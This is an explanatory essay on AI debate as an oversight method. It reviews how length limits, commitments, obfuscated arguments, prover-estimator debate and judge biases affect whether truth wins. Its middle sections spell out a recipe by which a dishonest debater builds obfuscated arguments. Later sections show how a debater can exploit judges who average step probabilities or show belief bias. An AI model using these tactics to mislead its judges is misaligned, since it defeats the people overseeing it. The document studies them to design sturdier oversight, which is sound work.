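The two-fact side wins under a limit of two facts and loses under a limit of ten, so the short limit favors the truth if that side is right and defeats it if the ten-fact side is right. In general, a short limit favors the side whose best few facts are strongest, and the formula doesn't determine whether that side is right.

The two cases are not equally common, though. If the judge weighs the facts correctly, the ten-fact side will be right in 88% of debates with this evidence, so the judge would be right 88% of the time with ten rounds and 12% of the time with two. Kovařík and Carey define the true answer to such a question as the belief that all the evidence supports, so under their definition there is no error when all the evidence is shown.

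A short limit can still be better on average if the judge overrates weak facts. Suppose the ten weak facts are worth 0.1 each but the judge counts each as 0.5. The two-fact side is then right 88% of the time, but after ten rounds the judge would believe the other side. If the debate stopped after two rounds, the judge would believe the two-fact side. We would need experiments to find out whether real judges make this mistake.

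When the evidence is independent, the order of speaking doesn't matter, because the sum is the same either way. The judge can also stop early if both sides show their strongest facts first. With a limit of five rounds, the ten-fact side is 2.0 behind after the second round and can gain at most 1.5 in the remaining three, so the verdict is already certain. With a limit of ten, it could still gain 4.0, so the judge has to keep listening.

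### Facts that come in parts

A debater may also be able to reveal only part of a fact, such as someone's city but not their address. Kovařík and Carey model this by letting a debater reveal one binary digit of one fact per turn. The judge learns from the first digit which half of the range the fact's numerical value lies in, from the second which quarter, and so on.

They then assume that the facts differ in importance in a known way. The first can change the answer by at most L/2, the second by at most L/4, and each later one by half as much again. After N rounds the error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. With L = 1, this is 1/8 after nine rounds and about 0.001 after 100. (For short debates their proof supports a slightly weaker figure, for example 11% after 16 rounds where the formula gives 6%.)

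The bound applies to both sides, so under these conditions a short limit makes the result less precise without letting either debater push the judge far from the truth. But the bound requires that most facts have little effect on the answer. In the claim that needs ten facts, any one of them can change the answer from 1 to 0. L would then have to be 1,024, and the formula gives no guarantee until the debate exceeds 100 rounds.

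### Judges who consider why a debater chose these facts

Some of the harm from short limits occurs because the judge takes every fact at face value. In the case with ten facts, the dishonest side knew all of them and could have won by showing one that failed, but it talked about irrelevant facts instead. A judge who noticed this could conclude that all ten hold, even after seeing only six.

*A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) gives an example with ten voters. If a friend who knows how all ten will vote mentions three who support candidate A, a listener can reasonably expect A to win. But if the speaker is trying to promote A, the same three names mean little, because anyone promoting A would have picked supporters to mention.

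The economists Glazer and Rubinstein have worked out which rules minimize a judge's errors when there is time for only a few facts. Their first model, in *Debates and Decisions* (2001), has five facts, each equally likely to favor either side. The side with at least three is right. Both debaters know all five facts, but the judge can hear only two in total, and debaters can show only facts in their own favor. There are 32 equally likely combinations of the five facts.

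Suppose first that each debater shows one fact and the judge counts them. Unless all five facts favor the same side, the count is tied at one each and the judge has to guess. On average, the judge reaches the wrong verdict in 15 of the 32 possible combinations. The table compares this with rules that Glazer and Rubinstein analyze.

| Rule | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Each side shows one fact, and the judge counts | 15 |
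| One debater speaks and wins with any two facts | 10 |
| Both debaters speak at once, under the best rule for this format | 5 |
| One debater speaks and wins only with two facts from the same group | 4 |
| One debater speaks and the other replies, under the best rule for this format | 3 |

The rule with groups divides the facts into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}. A speaker with three facts always has two in the same group, so an honest speaker never loses. A speaker with only two facts should lose, and wins only if both are in the same group, which is true of four of the ten possible pairs. The judge hears no more than before but makes fewer than half as many errors.

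The best rule specifies which replies count. If the first debater shows fact 1, the second can win only by showing fact 2. A second debater who shows fact 4 instead has in effect admitted that fact 2 favors the opponent. Fact 3 can be answered only with fact 4, and each of the other facts has two acceptable replies. The rule still leaves three errors, two favoring the first debater and one favoring the second.

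People seem to reason a little like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine debating whether education had improved in most capital cities. Their opponent has shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and they have time to name only one city where it improved. Half of the 38 students chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, although Manila's closeness to Bangkok is irrelevant to the question. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels.

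But the best rule is hard to explain to a judge because the permitted replies look arbitrary. Glazer and Rubinstein also looked for the best debate rule for these five cities that refers only to whether a city is in the Far East. Under that rule, the second debater must answer a Far Eastern city with another one, and any other city with one outside the Far East. This leads to seven errors, while requiring a single speaker to show two cities from the same group leads to only four. When judges can follow only simple rules, adding an opponent may not reduce errors if each side can present only one fact.

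Letting debaters present facts that favor the other side helps more. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a rule for this case that produces no errors, although the judge still hears only two facts. Under this rule, the first debater can concede one fact, and the second must then show that one of three specified others also favors its side. The limit on the number of facts does less harm in this case than the restriction to favorable ones.

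### Checking one fact out of two

In a later model, the judge verifies what a single speaker says. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004), an employer wants to hire a candidate only if the candidate performed well enough on average in two previous jobs, but has time to interview only one of the two former employers.

Suppose performance in each job is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the employer wants an average of at least 1/2. If the employer hires any candidate who can show a score of 1/2 in one job, no good candidate is rejected, but half of the unsuitable ones are hired because they point to their better score. The overall error rate is 1/4. Raising the threshold to 2/3 compensates for the candidate's freedom to choose which job to mention, and lowers the error rate to 1/6, the lowest possible. The employer then rejects one in nine good candidates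 and hires two in nine unsuitable ones.

Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that no rule can eliminate errors in such a situation. Suppose one candidate did well in both jobs, a second only in the first job and a third only in the second, and only the first candidate deserves to be hired. The second candidate can pass as the first if the employer checks the first job, and the third can if the employer checks the second. A rule can change who benefits from the errors, but the probabilities of an error for these three candidates always add up to at least 1.

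Sometimes the judge does better by choosing the fact to check at random. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to examine only one. The judge can't tell from one witness's account whether the two agree, but can ask the lawyer to state both accounts first and then toss a coin to decide which witness to examine. If the witnesses actually agree, the lawyer has to misstate at least one account, and the judge will catch this at least half the time. With ten possible accounts, all equally likely for each witness, this method leads to the wrong verdict in 5% of cases, compared with at least 9% for any rule without a random choice.

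Randomness doesn't help in the 2006 model, where the speaker chooses which facts to show and the judge cannot pick one to check. In both models, as long as the number of possible situations is finite, the judge has no reason to abandon the best rule after hearing the speaker, so the rule doesn't rely on the judge keeping a promise to follow it.

### How commitments lower the cost of a proof

A commitment in a debate works like the lawyer's specific claim, which has to be made before the judge checks anything. If each of the contract's twelve conditions had even odds of being met and the limit were one fact, a judge in feature debate who had seen the honest side's fact would put the chance of compliance at only 1 in 2,048.

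Making the debater who argues for breach name the failed condition, and stand by that claim, removes this handicap:

| | Facts only | The denier names a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side's cost if the supplier complied | 12 | 1 |
| Honest side's cost if the supplier breached | 1 | 1 |

A limit of one fact per side, which made compliance impossible to defend, now gives both answers the same chance.

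Glazer and Rubinstein's 2001 paper gives a similar solution for the five-fact question. The first debater lists three facts it says favor it, and the second wins only by showing that one of them does not. If the first debater has three such facts, the second cannot refute any of them. If it has fewer, at least one item on the list must be false. The judge sees at most one fact and decides correctly in all 32 combinations, without a table of permitted replies.

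Claims also help with the calculation in which the last step can flip the answer. If a debater has to state whether each half contains an odd or even number of sign errors, the halving method settles a 1,024-step calculation in ten rounds, whereas feature debate might have to show all 1,024 steps. The tiny reading limits in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work are likewise possible because debaters can make claims that the other side can challenge.

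Kovařík and Carey leave claims of this kind out of their model but consider them critical for the success of debate. Their negative results therefore apply to debates in which each side presents facts without such claims.

Commitments put the burden on the side that must be specific, which can hurt an honest debater who knows that something is wrong but not where. If an audit shows that the supplier failed one of the twelve conditions but doesn't show which, a debater who must name one will probably name the wrong one and lose, despite being right that the supplier failed. The spot checks of Li and colleagues don't put this burden on the opponent.

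### An early experiment with four or six pixels

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment on a debate of this type in 2018, when language models could not yet hold a useful debate. They used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw a whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The programs took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network, until it had seen four or six pixels in total.

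In one version of the experiment, the liar had to name its digit before either side revealed a pixel. In the other, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so it could change its plan during the game. The debaters chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations and checking the judge's verdicts on the outcomes, which made their play against this judge close to perfect.

| | Six pixels | Four pixels | Change in points |
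|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy with random pixels | 59.4% | 48.2% | −11.2 |
| Honest win rate, liar may change its digit | 74.4% | 59.7% | −14.7 |
| Honest win rate, liar names its digit first | 88.9% | 85.2% | −3.7 |

A lower evidence limit hurt the honest side in both versions, but much less when the liar had to commit. Irving and colleagues explain that when the liar names a digit, the honest side has fewer possible arguments to cover. Commitment also made speaking order matter less. With four pixels, moving second instead of first raised the honest win rate by 17 points without commitment and by only 3 with it.

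Two details make the effect of the limit less clear. Irving and colleagues trained a separate judge for each number of pixels, and the judge for four pixels was less accurate even when nobody was trying to mislead it. That lower accuracy could explain most of the drop in the version without commitment. Commitment also changed the judge's task from choosing among ten digits to choosing between two. This put the liar at a disadvantage, which Irving and colleagues partly offset by trying all nine wrong digits for each image and counting the game as a win for the liar if any of them worked.

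The debaters could reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit. The most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, such as calling a 5 an 8. An honest debater could have refuted that lie by revealing a single blank pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules didn't allow it.

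## Long arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

A debater can know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of the argument for it is wrong. Halving the argument and pointing to one faulty step both fail here, because they require the honest debater to say where the error is. Researchers at OpenAI encountered this problem in 2019 and 2020 while testing debate with people as debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater can create it on purpose. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (2020). Some length limits exclude them, but also exclude some true answers.

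### The OpenAI debates about physics

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the first half-year of this work in *Writeup* (2020). The team first paid online workers to judge informal debates in which two people took turns making statements of up to 350 characters. The workers tended to rush. But even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable, because the dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer the discussion away from the weak parts of their case.

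The team then chose problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, which need little calculation but confuse most people. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader must say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In each round, both debaters supported their positions with two to four claims in at most 250 characters, and had another 250 for objections. One disputed objection became the topic of the next round, and the last round decided the debate.

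These short turns caused a new problem because they often left terms ambiguous. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, a larger displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement stays the same. The dishonest debater could switch to whichever meaning suited the objection. The judge couldn't simply penalize vagueness, because the honest debater had the same 250-character limit and was often vague too.

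To prevent this, the team let debaters question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the disputed statement. The copy doesn't know what happened later in the debate, so it can't tell which meaning will be convenient. A debater could ask the same question about ten times and show the judge one of the answers. If the copies agree on a meaning, the honest side attacks whichever claim is false under that meaning. If they disagree, the honest side shows the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a person, so the human debaters went back and replayed a debate when an answer was surprising. The team also designed a version in which a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds answers the question.

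The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the debaters can clarify short statements without giving the judge much more to read. In theory, it also extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

### Knowing that an argument is wrong but not where

Questioning a copy of the opponent cannot expose a flaw that the opponent doesn't know about either. In one debate, Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of a question about two pipes that squirt water. She was confident that without friction both would squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, by which faster-flowing water has lower pressure. She argued that the pressure would therefore differ between the pipes, and that the one with the higher pressure would squirt farther.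 As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

A judge might find the point about perpetual motion convincing enough. But the judge would then be weighing two whole arguments against each other, and the researchers wanted debates to end in a small claim that the judge could check. (A judge who can't follow a flaw that the honest side *has* found is a separate problem.)

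Barnes and Christiano later wrote out arguments of this kind about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At each early fork, it was unclear which branch contained the mistake, and the only way they knew to find it was to go through every claim. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

They also give a general recipe. In its simplest logical form, it works like this:

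1. The dishonest debater has to defend a false claim, F. It picks another claim, A, that neither side can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false.
2. It argues that A is true, and that if A is true then F is true.
3. Exactly one of these two statements is wrong. If A is false, it is the first, and if A is true, it is the second. The honest debater knows that F is false but doesn't know about A, so it has to guess which statement to dispute.
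4. The dishonest debater defends the disputed statement in the same way, with a new claim that neither side can settle.

If the dishonest debater split every statement in two like this, ten rounds would produce 1,024 statements, exactly one of them false. The honest debater could reach the false one only by guessing right ten times in a row.

A liar can also defeat the halving method for counting if both debaters can only estimate the counts for large ranges. Suppose a liar overstates a total by 100 and divides the excess evenly each time it splits a range. After ten rounds, the average excess per range is about 0.1, so roughly nine times out of ten the debaters would end at a small range where the liar's count is correct.

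### A thousand steps and one flaw

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random finds the flaw 1% of the time, and would have to check 500 for an even chance. Random checks work much better if the conclusion can be false only when many steps are wrong:

| Flawed steps out of 1,000 | Chance that ten random checks find one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
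| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 65% |

Asking how likely each step is to be right doesn't help much either. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being sound, there is only about a 37% chance that all 1,000 are, so the argument probably contains an error even though no single step looks suspect. A 90% reliable argument would need steps that are each about 99.99% reliable, and few judges can tell 99.9% from 99.99%.

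Honest arguments run into the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of some honest physics arguments, and each already had around 30 claims. The two sides gave similar probabilities for each claim, differing at most by about 100% versus 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

When one debater presents a long argument and the other says it must contain an error somewhere, the judge sees almost the same thing whether the argument is honest or an obfuscated lie. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is right, and so are almost all the steps in an obfuscated lie.

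### What a limit on written arguments shuts out

A speech limit doesn't stop an obfuscated argument, because the dishonest side doesn't have to write most of it down. With the recipe above, a 30-round debate contains only 60 statements, while the full argument would contain more than a billion. A round limit gives the honest side fewer guesses to get right, but the debate may then end on a claim that is still too large for the judge to check.

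A more promising limit applies to the whole argument. In the comments on Barnes and Christiano's post, a reader suggested that both debaters first write out their complete arguments in language the judge understands. Each could then quote short passages from the other's text during the debate. The honest side would look for a contradiction or an unsupported statement, and the dishonest side would have to answer by quoting the sentences that support the challenged statement.

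The researchers replied that this would work and was close to how they expected people to run debates in practice. But it covers only questions whose full argument is short enough to write down. Debate would then settle problems in the complexity class MA instead of PSPACE. MA contains problems with a proof of manageable length that a judge can check in a reasonable time, with the help of random choices.

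*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that the full argument might be so long because an AI system may have learned shortcuts that people don't share. Suppose it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take another 1,000 steps to justify to a person. Writing everything out takes a million steps. If the debaters expand only the one step they dispute, they write 2,000. But this requires the honest debater to know which step to dispute, and in an obfuscated argument it doesn't.

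A cap of 100,000 written steps rules out the billion-step lie, but it also rules out the million-step case for a true answer. Barnes and Christiano think many true answers are in this position. Experts can often be 90% confident in an answer for good reasons, yet be unable to write an argument in which a layperson could verify every step. The cap favors the honest side when the true answer has a complete case short enough to fit. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how the rules treat claims that nobody has proved.

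### Arguing that the whole argument is untrustworthy

Another reader in the same comments proposed that the honest side could also stop looking for the flaw and argue that the opponent's whole argument is of a kind nobody should trust.

The honest side might well be able to answer such an argument in one of Barnes and Christiano's own examples. The dishonest side claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is prime. It divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none contains a factor. The honest side can show with a quick test that the number is not prime, but to say which range is wrong it would have to find a factor, which nobody is known to have done. It can explain to the judge that testing whether a number is prime is easy and factoring it is hard. If the opponent then finds no error in the proof that the test works, the proof is probably sound, whereas the honest side's failure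 to find the wrong range is very weak evidence that the number is prime.

In physics, the difference is harder to explain. Barnes and Christiano looked for signs of obfuscated arguments, such as being long and fragile or not matching how the debater actually reached its conclusion. But honest arguments often have both features. An expert who relies on intuition has to construct a separate argument for a judge who doesn't share it. The researchers agreed that challenging the whole argument was the obvious next step, but worried that an expert's only reason for suspicion might be a feeling, from solving many such problems, that the approach is messy, which a judge can't check.

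Either side can call a long argument untrustworthy. The accusation takes one sentence, but answering it may require defending the whole argument. If judges accept the accusation without support, a tight speech limit will help the dishonest side defeat correct long arguments.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests a test that would give the judge some evidence. In the factoring example, the honest side could multiply two secret primes and ask a fresh copy of the opponent whether a given range contains a factor of the result. If the copy claims to know and is wrong, the opponent has claimed an ability it lacks. The test requires problems that a debater can create together with their solutions, and some problems in cryptography can't be created this way. A reader objected that the copy could say "I don't know." The reply was that this answer would count against the opponent only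 if the invented problem was known to be about as hard as the real one, and that nobody had worked out how to guarantee that match in difficulty.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) change what the honest side has to do. Their protocol, called prover-estimator debate, doesn't require the opponent to find the flaw, but only to say how likely each part of the argument is to be right. Alice is the prover, who defends an answer, and Bob is the estimator:

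1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob gives the probability that it is right.
2. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims. She also says whether Bob's last estimate was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
4. These new estimates imply a probability for the main claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier estimate, Alice gains points if she named the right direction and loses points if she named the wrong one.
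5. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most mistaken, and they repeat the process with that subclaim.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last small claim, and the protocol compares Bob's estimate with that verdict.

Suppose Alice splits the 1,000-step argument with one flaw into ten parts, then one of those into ten smaller parts, and then one of those into ten steps. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but not where the flaw is. He gives the conclusion a probability of 0% and each of the ten parts 90%, because exactly one of them is wrong. In the next round he gives each smaller part 99%, and in the last round each step 99.9%.

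Bob's estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing on average before the last step. If she then says that 99.9% is too low, she is right 999 times out of 1,000 and gains 0.001 points each time. The other time, she has picked the flawed step and loses 0.999 points, so her average gain is zero. If Bob instead had to choose which part to dispute, he would have to guess, and Alice would win 999 times out of 1,000.

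*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares looking for the flaw in a long argument to reviewing a program written as one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer may not be able to say where, and the programmer may not know either. In this protocol, the reviewer can express this doubt without finding a bug.

### What the protocol guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice earns at least a certain minimum reward, whatever Bob does, if she is honest, knows whether each of her subclaims is true and has a stable argument (explained below). They also prove that if she lies, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward close to zero and needs only moderately more computing power than she uses. Training should therefore push Alice toward true answers, even though an individual debate may not reveal who is right.

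The second result has practical limits. In the proof, the bound on Bob's work grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so Alice can use only a few subclaims at a time. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it constructs that strategy using the true answers, so in practice training would have to find it. In the comments on the 2025 post, Irving adds that Bob must be about as capable as Alice, as in the original game.

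Stability matters because a dishonest Bob can also exploit small probabilities. Suppose all 1,000 steps are right, and Bob gives the same estimates as before, from 0% for the conclusion to 99.9% for each step. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.1 percentage points on each step, so Alice can gain 0.001 points in every debate. That is hard to tell apart from the zero that a liar earns on average.

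An argument is stable if small errors about its parts can't add up to a large error about the whole. More exactly, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim must change with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is the same fixed number as in the spot checks of Li and colleagues. For a claim that needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, so a 10% error about each can turn a certain truth into a certain falsehood. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem. The current version (July 2026) corrects the definition and the theorem.

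Longer arguments are often needed for stability. In the earlier example of a majority among 99 published papers, ρ is 50 if Alice lists only 50 supporting papers, about 4 if she lists 66, and about 2 if she lists all 99. If she could cite at most 50 papers, she could present only the most fragile version of her case, even if every paper supported her.

### Honest arguments that fail the condition

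Barnes objected in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs in which every step has to be right. She doesn't think the protocol solves the examples in her original post. In her view, the difficulty was always to accept honest long arguments while rejecting dishonest ones that look the same, and rejecting everything that might be obfuscated is safe but doesn't solve that problem.

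Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol rejects some correct arguments. They argue that it needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe, because a lie earns little on average even when the argument for it is unstable. Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, even if most arguments for it are fragile. They also think people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many uncertain human judgments all being right. For mathematics, where a single wrong step can ruin a proof, they suggest that debaters supply proofs a computer can check.

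This is a good answer for questions like whether most studies support a drug, where many separate findings point the same way. It is weaker for claims like the one about the contract with twelve conditions. It is unclear how often the answers people care about have stable arguments. Barnes acknowledges that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, and that her recipe may not work for every false claim.

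The newer protocol by Li and colleagues has the same restriction but a stronger guarantee. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, not just on average, and whatever the other debater does. This should make training easier, because Bob doesn't need a new strategy each time Alice changes hers.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. Small models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters debated questions about long passages, and stronger models judged the final claims. Neither side learned much. The prover's reward stayed near or below zero, and the estimator's accuracy fluctuated without clearly improving. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave most of them a probability near 50% even though it could see the passage.

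Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how language models learn, not just to the models' size. Results from three small models are weak evidence for this explanation, especially because the prover could not break a claim into relevant parts. They kept the debates shallow to save computing power and didn't plant hidden flaws, so the experiment didn't test whether the protocol stops obfuscation. Irving believes most debate experiments since 2018 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and wants researchers to build question sets designed to provoke them.

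## How judges handle arguments with many steps

If the honest debater knows which step is wrong, the argument is no longer obfuscated, but the judge still has to understand the objection and decide what it means for the answer. To do this, the judge may need to check a single step, keep several steps in mind at once, and combine the probabilities of uncertain steps into one. Short speeches may make steps easier to check and remember, but they don't help a judge who combines the probabilities wrongly.

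### One inference from a proof thousands of pages long

In the debate about Lemma 23.8, the judge has never studied the field of mathematics that the proof covers and doesn't know what most of the words mean. The debaters therefore have to continue until they disagree about one small inference. Irving and colleagues give this example:

1. The free functor from sets to groups is a forgetful functor's left adjoint.
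2. Forgetful functors are unique.
3. Left adjoints are unique.
4. Therefore, the free functor from sets to groups is unique.

Alice accepts the first three statements and denies the fourth. The judge may not know what a functor is but can still see that Alice is wrong, because the same reasoning works with familiar words. For example, if the crown prince is the eldest son of the king, there is only one king, and a king has only one eldest son, then there is only one crown prince.

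Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy. They don't know whether people are good at checking statements full of unfamiliar words, or whether a debater could slip in a flawed inference that looks logical. A word with two meanings might be enough to hide the flaw. For example, mathematicians call left adjoints unique even when there are several, if they are equivalent in a precise sense. If Bob used "unique" loosely in the premises and strictly in the conclusion, the inference would fail, and a judge who didn't know the terms would probably miss it. Alice could explain the difference, but she would need more words than Bob needed to create the confusion.

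### Belief bias

Judges who know something about the subject can also show belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by how believable its conclusion is, not by its logic. For example, the argument that all mammals breathe air, dogs breathe air, and therefore dogs are mammals is easy to accept because the conclusion is true, but the same reasoning would make lizards mammals. In a debate, this bias helps the side whose answer sounds more plausible to the judge, so it hurts the honest side when the truth is surprising.

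Irving and colleagues list psychological findings on who is prone to belief bias and when. In one study, cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted it. In another, people who were better at thinking of alternative versions of an argument's premises showed less of it. Two studies found that time pressure affects belief bias, but a third did not. If time pressure makes it worse, limiting how much a judge has to read could help, since a judge with ten minutes has more time for each step when reading 500 words than when reading 5,000.

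Strong debaters would probably also learn to influence the judge's beliefs. Irving and colleagues note that this helps only if belief bias is easier to reduce than to amplify.

### Judges who see only a few statements at a time

A judge may understand every step of an argument but be unable to keep the whole argument in mind. Irving and colleagues consider a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, debate with such a judge can still decide every problem in PSPACE, as long as each statement isn't too long. In the debate about counting primes, for example, the judge needs only the current range and the counts for its two halves, and can forget the earlier rounds.

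Ordinary arguments are harder to divide into short pieces. If a debater uses a word in one sense in statement 4 and in another in statement 60, no three consecutive statements contain both. The opponent would have to use part of a speech to repeat statement 4 next to statement 60. Irving and colleagues also think that judging this way feels unnatural and that people may make more errors doing it.

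In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, the research organization Ought (2020) tested a stricter version, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against each step. At least four people judged each step, and the procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

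When judges saw only the claim, the procedure classified 55% of 49 claims correctly. Accuracy rose to 65% when they also saw quotations for and against the claim, and to 69% when the argument had subclaims as well. But Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the judgments, and the data don't show whether the subclaims really helped.

The procedure was also much more accurate on false claims than on true ones. In the version with subclaims, it rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. In debate terms, the honest side won 96% of the time when attacking a false claim and 42% when defending a true one. With a different pass mark, the procedure accepted 12 true claims but also 9 false ones.

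Requiring judges to accept every step puts long honest arguments at a disadvantage. If judges wrongly rejected 1% of sound steps, an honest argument with 100 steps would fail 63% of the time. A debate in which only the disputed step counts avoids this problem.

In eight of the nine cases where a false claim passed, judges had not noticed that evidence was missing. The critic couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations from the review. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The review called the characters "kids" and "brats," meaning immature adults, but those words were enough to support the claim. The evidence limit helped the dishonest side in this case because the signs that the characters were older were scattered through the review and hard to fit into a 200-character quotation.

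### Ten steps at 90% each

Many steps in real arguments are only probable. Suppose an answer is right only if ten steps all hold, and each has a 90% chance of holding. If the steps are independent, so that an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely, the chance that all ten hold is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. (If the same doubtful assumption lies behind all ten, the chance could be as high as 90%.)

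People tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between bets. Most chose to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time, rather than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins 48% of the time and the second wins 50%.

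They made the opposite mistake with bets that needed only one success. The chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles is 52%, but most people preferred the even bet.

An argument with seven steps, each 90% likely to be correct, is like the bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row, and the objection that at least one step is wrong is like the bet on drawing at least one red marble. A judge who reasons like the people in Bar-Hillel's experiment therefore overestimates how likely the argument is to be right and underestimates how likely the objection is.

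Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, explain both errors by anchoring. People start from the probability of a single draw and don't adjust it enough. Extra detail can even make a prediction seem more likely. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes a later experiment by the same two psychologists with 115 professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance of both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave higher figures.

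The marble bets show the direction of the error but not its size, which Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) measured in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*. Students watched a computer draw marbles from several boxes, then estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from each of two boxes. Their estimates were 18 percentage points too high on average. After seeing twice as many draws, they ranked the combinations more accurately but still overestimated their probabilities by 17 points.

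In a second experiment, some students could see their own estimates for the single boxes while they worked out the combined chance. Their average error was 8 points, compared with 20 for students who had to remember the figures. Most of those who worked from memory seemed to take a weighted average of the two probabilities, with more weight on the lower one. For chances of 50% and 80%, Nilsson and colleagues' model of this averaging gives 56%, but the correct answer is 40%. When the figures stayed on the screen, about half of the students' answers fitted multiplication better than averaging.

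### Which side gains from the error

Overestimating a chain of uncertain steps helps the side that relies on it, whether or not that side is honest, but it also makes the judge wrong more often. In debates like the ten-step example, the side with the chain is right 35% of the time. A judge who averages the steps' probabilities will believe that side with 90% confidence, while a judge who multiplies them will choose the other side and be right 65% of the time.

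A longer speech limit gives debaters more room to exploit a judge that averages the probabilities of an argument's steps. A debater could divide one claim that has a 35% chance of being true into ten steps at 90% each. The judge's belief in the claim would then rise from 35% to 90%, although the evidence is the same. A debater could also raise the average by adding steps that are almost certain. A step at 60% and another at 95% average about 78%, but the chance that both hold is only 57%. This differs from verbosity bias because the judge is responding to the probabilities, not the amount of text.

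The opponent can reply in one sentence by multiplying the probabilities, but the judge has to accept that this is the right way to combine them. Irving and colleagues warn that a debater may have to convince the judge that a method of reasoning is sound before using it, and that this might be impossible. Research on jurors shows that even multiplication may need explaining.

### Mock jurors and claims with several elements

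In most US civil cases, the plaintiff must show that each element of a claim is more likely true than not. Irvine (2024), in *Paradoxes and Probabilities*, asked 766 people recruited online to judge a home buyer's lawsuit against the seller over the house's plumbing. Some had to consider two elements, such as whether the seller knew that a statement was false, and others four.

| | Two elements | Four elements |
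|---|---|---|
| Average probability that the buyer had proved the case | 66% | 68% |
| Share who found for the buyer | 75% | 74% |

Doubling the number of things the buyer had to prove made almost no difference. The participants did pay attention to the evidence, since the average probability was 82% when it was strong and 53% when it was weak.

In another study, Irvine gave 251 people the probability of each of two elements in twelve cases and checked which rule best fitted their answers. Averaging best fitted the answers of 139 people, and multiplication those of only 21. The others relied mainly on one of the two probabilities or followed no clear rule. A short introduction to probability before the cases raised the share who multiplied from 4% to 12%. In four of the cases, each element was more likely than not, but the product of their probabilities was below 50%, and 68% of participants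 found for the plaintiff in all four.

People don't all combine probabilities in the same way, as Beyth-Marom (1981) also concluded in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*. A debater's presentation that corrects one judge's error may therefore not correct another's.

Legal scholars disagree about whether jurors should multiply the probabilities of a claim's elements. The elements often depend on each other, and some scholars think jurors should instead compare the two sides' explanations and choose the more plausible one. The question is simpler in AI debate because the judge has to pick the right answer. If an answer needs every step to hold, the judge needs to know how likely it is that they all do.

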